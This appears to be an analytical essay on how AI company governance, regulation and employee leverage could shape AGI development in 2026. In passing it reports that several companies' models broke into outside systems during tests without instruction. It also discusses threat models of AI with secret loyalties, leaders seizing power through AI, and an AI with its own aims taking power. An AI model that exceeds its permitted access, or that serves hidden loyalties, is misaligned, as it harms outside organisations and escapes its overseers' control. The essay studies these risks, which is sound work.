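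Competition is the hardest problem to address through voluntary checks, because a company that accepts a burdensome check may lose ground to one that does not. A rule that binds every developer in a market avoids this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now asks for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators at all frontier companies. The legislation would also limit how fast they could develop AI, and in particular stop AI from fully taking over the work of building its successors. No such federal law existed by early December.

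Outside checks are much more effective when they provide both information about flaws and the power to get them fixed than when they provide only one. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that the company has a 30% chance of finding on its own and a 90% chance of finding with an outside audit. If executives fix only 20% of the flaws they hear about, the audit raises the chance of a fix from 6% to 18%. If a regulator can order repairs, and so gets 80% of known flaws fixed, the chance is 24% without an audit and 72% with one.

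### Power in the hands of the state

If the problem is that too few people control AI, giving a government the power to stop AI development could make the problem worse, because a government could control every AI company, while a founder who controls one company has no authority over the others.

In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank. Anthropic had also reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. The order suggests that governments are not always too slow to act. But officials may use their power over AI companies without giving the public a reason it can assess, and the government may want the dangerous capabilities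 for itself.

Governments have limits that founders lack, since voters can replace a government and courts can overturn its orders. Those limits work best when the government's power is narrow. A regulator that can delay a release for a fixed period, but must publish its reasons and defend them in court, would check the company without running it. An official who can decide for undisclosed reasons which models exist and who may use them would have more control over AI than any chief executive has now.

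Dividing the power among several authorities would also help. The attorneys general of two states obtained safety conditions from OpenAI without gaining control of its research. Olson (2026) argues in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Britain is better placed than the United States to provide government oversight, and Ball would spread the work among competing private bodies. But an authority that controls only one market can usually do no more than shut a company out of that market, and the company may decide to do without it. An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous model could also abuse that power, so the case for creating one depends on how likely a catastrophe is without it.

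## How company governance could change the course of AGI development

A company's governance matters to AGI development only if a decision inside the company leads to a different result for everyone else. Four kinds of decision could do this: how much research to hand to AI, whether to keep the strongest models secret, what values to train into them, and how leaders use the power AGI would give them.

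### How much research to hand to AI

A company's executives decide how much of its research to delegate to its AI systems. If they delegate more, research speeds up and stronger models arrive sooner. Safety reviews, board meetings and legislation still take as long as before, so AGI could arrive after fewer checks. If models improve twice as fast, they advance as much during a three-month safety review as they used to in six months.

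Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company can meet it in either of two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to see, or expect to see, its models improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. For the second, automated research must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed up progress even more.

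On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in its test report on Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the report assessed a single model, while the statement to investors was about where the company's research is heading.

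It makes sense to count expectations, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued on November 6 that METR's assessment showed Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not done so by mid-July. They and Cotra therefore disagree about a few months, which is a long time if Cotra is right that simply extrapolating the compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

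Meeting the threshold has so far changed little about who decides. Executives still set the pace of development, subject to the board. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, watch staff and AI systems for suspicious behaviour, and publish reports for outside review, but none of the plans that Zinner describes requires the company to delegate less research to AI. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

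Google DeepMind has given two accounts of how much AI is speeding up its research. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led the lab since August, credited its recent gains and faster releases to progress in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that AI agents now control some of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models. Kavukcuoglu said the lab was still far from running the full cycle without people and did not intend to give up human supervision entirely.

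Both accounts could be true if AI improves parts of the work without yet making the whole process much faster. Google also has different incentives in each setting. Its safety framework requires extra approval for high-risk internal uses of a model that is very good at AI research, so a finding of rapid acceleration could be inconvenient in a safety report, though it may impress investors in a newspaper interview. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Google has not said how much computing power its agents control or how much of the gain came from automation.

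The weakest step in this argument is the last one, that one company's pace affects when AGI arrives. If Anthropic delegated less research to its models, OpenAI or Google might still reach the same capability at about the same time.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A company may decide that a model is too dangerous or too valuable to release. Only some of its staff then know what the model can do, so fewer people can object to how the company uses it. If the company uses the model to build a stronger one, the gap between what the company can do and what the public knows will widen.

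Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who knows about a reckless project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of objecting in public. If 1,000 people know about it, the chance that at least one objects is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If only 50 know, the chance is about 5%, and it would be lower if the leaders had picked those 50 for their loyalty.

Anthropic's threshold shows how secrecy limits objections even when a company discloses something important. The public knows that Anthropic expects its progress to double, but not which future models it has in mind or when it expects them. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models. Critics who think the company is moving too fast have to argue without the forecasts it relied on.

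The weakest part of this argument is the claim that fewer people will object if fewer are informed, because secrets leak. The public learned of the worries about unreleased models from employees who spoke to Axios. But leaks usually come after the decision, and an employee who describes a danger without the test results is easy to dismiss.

Keeping a model secret is dangerous mainly when the company also keeps its test results secret. A company can withhold a model from customers and still show the results to regulators and outside evaluators. Releasing every model would be a poor remedy, since a model that could help someone make a pathogen is safer inside the company than on sale.

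### Who sets a model's values

A small group of employees writes the rules that training is supposed to make a model follow. Millions of people then use the model, and the company may use it to train its successors. A rule that someone chose for commercial or personal reasons could therefore influence how an AGI treats people and whose orders it obeys.

AI companies can rewrite their published rules for how their models behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, without asking shareholders or users. Anthropic's corporate charter is harder to change but much vaguer. Its stated purpose, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors who agree on that purpose can still disagree about whether a model should ever refuse an order from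 its own developer.

A change to a model's instructions can take effect quickly. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions the model received with every question, and promised to publish those instructions and stop employees from changing them without review. Users noticed within hours because Grok was public and the answers were bizarre. A subtle change would have been much harder for them to notice, and they could not have noticed one in a model that only the company used.

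The least reliable step is getting models to follow the written rules. Several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, although nobody had asked them to attack real organisations. If training does not reliably instil the rules, it matters less who writes them. Better training methods would therefore make governance more important, because a leader could count on the model to follow the rules, even bad ones.

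### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to such systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it is reasonable for people to drive much less.

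Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a February interview, Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." But he had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

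Rivals disagreed without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. His colleague Dean Ball, who in 2025 had proposed private oversight bodies for AI developers, told Axios that the handover view was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, though not everyone there thought it was good.

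Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said he opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it do a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

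Amodei, Wang and Altman all say that people should remain in charge of society, so their stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. They have said less about the harder question of when an AI's job amounts to governing. For example, an AI agent that decides which experiments get computing power also helps shape the next model, and Google's agents already run such experiments. Amodei seems to see the problem, because he said it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself, though Anthropic's own business plan depends on something close to that ability.

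If a handover happens, it may come through thousands of small delegations, each saving a manager some time. Boards would not vote on most of them. A company's statements of principle in November are therefore weaker evidence of its position than which decisions its rules require employees to make themselves, and whether anyone checks that they do.

### Leaders who escape their present checks

In 2025, the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Until now, anyone trying to take power illegitimately has needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI could do their work, their refusal would matter much less.

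They described three conditions that would make this more likely. AI systems might be loyal to one leader instead of to the law or an institution. They might have secret loyalties that their other users could not detect. Or a few people might have exclusive access to systems far stronger than anyone else's. Heads of state and the leaders of AI companies are among the people best placed to create these conditions. The three researchers proposed firm rules against using AI for such purposes, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for more than one group.

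Corporate governance affects all three conditions. Suppose the chief executive of a company with AGI can secretly change the model's instructions, as someone apparently did at xAI. Suppose also that the company earns enough from the model to do without investors, and that the government depends on it for defence. Shareholders, staff and officials could still object, but they would find it harder to make the chief executive comply. A rule requiring two independent people to approve any change to the model's training would block such a scheme at its first step, provided the chief executive could not dismiss them both.

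The step from commercial dominance to political power looks weakest. Governments have armies, courts and control over the electricity supply, and data centres are too large to hide. The US government has already shown that it will restrict access to a company's models at short notice. A leader who relied on AI instead of people would also have to trust it completely, with few people left to check its work. If the AI had aims of its own, it could end up with the power instead. Understanding this risk might deter a leader, but some people trust unsafe technology with their own lives, as Stockton Rush did with his submersible.

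Nobody has tried this with AGI, so research on the argument has to rely on reasoning and historical comparison. The probability may be low, but the possibility deserves attention because measures against it, such as divided authority and outside audits, also help against more ordinary failures.

### When resignations lose their force

All four kinds of decision depend on how much leaders need their employees. Employees can refuse to help automate their research in a careless way, report a secret project, object to a change in a model's values, or leave a company whose chief executive wants too much power. As AI does more of the work, these actions harm the company less.

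In 2023, about 95% of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. That figure allows a rough estimate of how much output an AI company would keep after a mass departure. Suppose that AI can do a share *a* of the company's work alone and that the rest shrinks in proportion to the staff. If 95% of employees leave, the company keeps *a* + 0.05(1 − *a*) of its output. The result depends heavily on which current estimate of *a* one uses.

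| Measure of what AI does | Value of *a* | Output left after 95% of staff leave |
|---|---|---|
| No work without people, as in 2023 | 0% | 5% |
| Code changes at Google that needed no human steering or contribution | 12% | 16% |
| Research and development work that Claude led at Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | 30% |
| Code that Claude wrote at Anthropic, September 2026 | 90% | about 90% |

The last row comes from The Straits Times, which reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code. That figure greatly overstates how well the company could manage without people, because engineers still tell the model what to write and review the result. The 26% is Anthropic's estimate, from a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, and relies on ratings by its models. People supervised that work too, so the true value of *a* is probably lower. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't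 Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports the Google figure in reverse, saying that 88% of code changes still needed a person.

A mass resignation would still cripple a frontier company's ability to compete. AI tools would make the engineers who stayed more productive than in the past. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Anthropic engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. But rivals with full staffs would have similar tools, so the depleted company would fall far behind them.

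Employees could quickly lose the leverage they get from threatening to resign. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of its research and development work in February and 26% six months later. If the share reached 90% and the work no longer needed supervision, a walkout by nearly everyone would reduce the company's output by about a tenth. Employees who want to use that leverage to win lasting protections, such as a direct channel to the board, would do better to ask while the company still needs them.

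Automation that reduces employees' bargaining power could also make a chief executive easier to dismiss. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, but employees forced his reinstatement by threatening to resign. At a highly automated company, the directors could dismiss a chief executive with less fear that the business would collapse. Power would shift towards whoever had the legal right to control the models and computers, which at Meta is Mark Zuckerberg and at OpenAI is ultimately the Foundation's board. A chief executive might still resist by controlling the passwords, or by having trained the systems to obey him. The directors would then need courts and police to enforce their decision, and enough technical help to take over the systems safely.

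### Rivals, computing power and governments

Several objections challenge the idea that boards will affect AGI much at all. They apply unevenly to the four routes from governance to outcome.

| Route | Would rivals cancel the effect of better governance? | Do other forces matter more? | Could one determined leader help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Largely, unless the company has a clear lead | Often: computing power limits speed, and only governments can bind everyone | Yes, for weeks or months |
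| Secrecy | No: each company's disclosures are useful by themselves | Governments may, because they can demand evidence | Yes, by publishing test results |
| Purpose | Partly: users can switch models, but most will not read the rules | Training methods may, if models do not follow the rules | Yes, but a successor could reverse the change |
| Power | No: strong rivals make a seizure of power harder | Governments probably do, unless they depend on the company | Yes, by accepting limits that are hard to undo |

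The objection about rivals is strongest when it concerns the pace of development. As in the example of two racing companies, a company that slows down alone may lose the race without making anyone much safer. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry did not unite behind a slowdown in September 2026. But competition helps prevent a seizure of power, because several companies with similar models can check one another. Merging the leading companies into a single cautious project would reduce the pressure to hurry but increase the danger from whoever led it.

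Computing power limits what boards can choose. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, which turned the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A supplier that withheld chips could slow the company more surely than its trustees could. Better algorithms can loosen this limit by getting more from the same chips. They spread between companies as researchers publish and change jobs, whatever any one board decides.

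Still, a company's managers decide what to use its chips and algorithms for, including how much computing power goes to safety research and whether AI agents may allocate the rest. Governments could decide some of these questions by law. Until they do, corporate governance has the most influence over what a company keeps secret and what it uses its technology for, because a company can act alone on these without falling far behind its rivals.

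A founder with enough votes to ignore investors could limit how much research the company lets AI do. This would make the most difference at a company well ahead of its rivals, because it could accept a delay of a few months without losing its lead.

But the power to slow down only helps if whoever holds it intends to use it. Anthropic has more reason than most companies to know how fast AI research is accelerating, but Mowshowitz concluded from its October filing that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.
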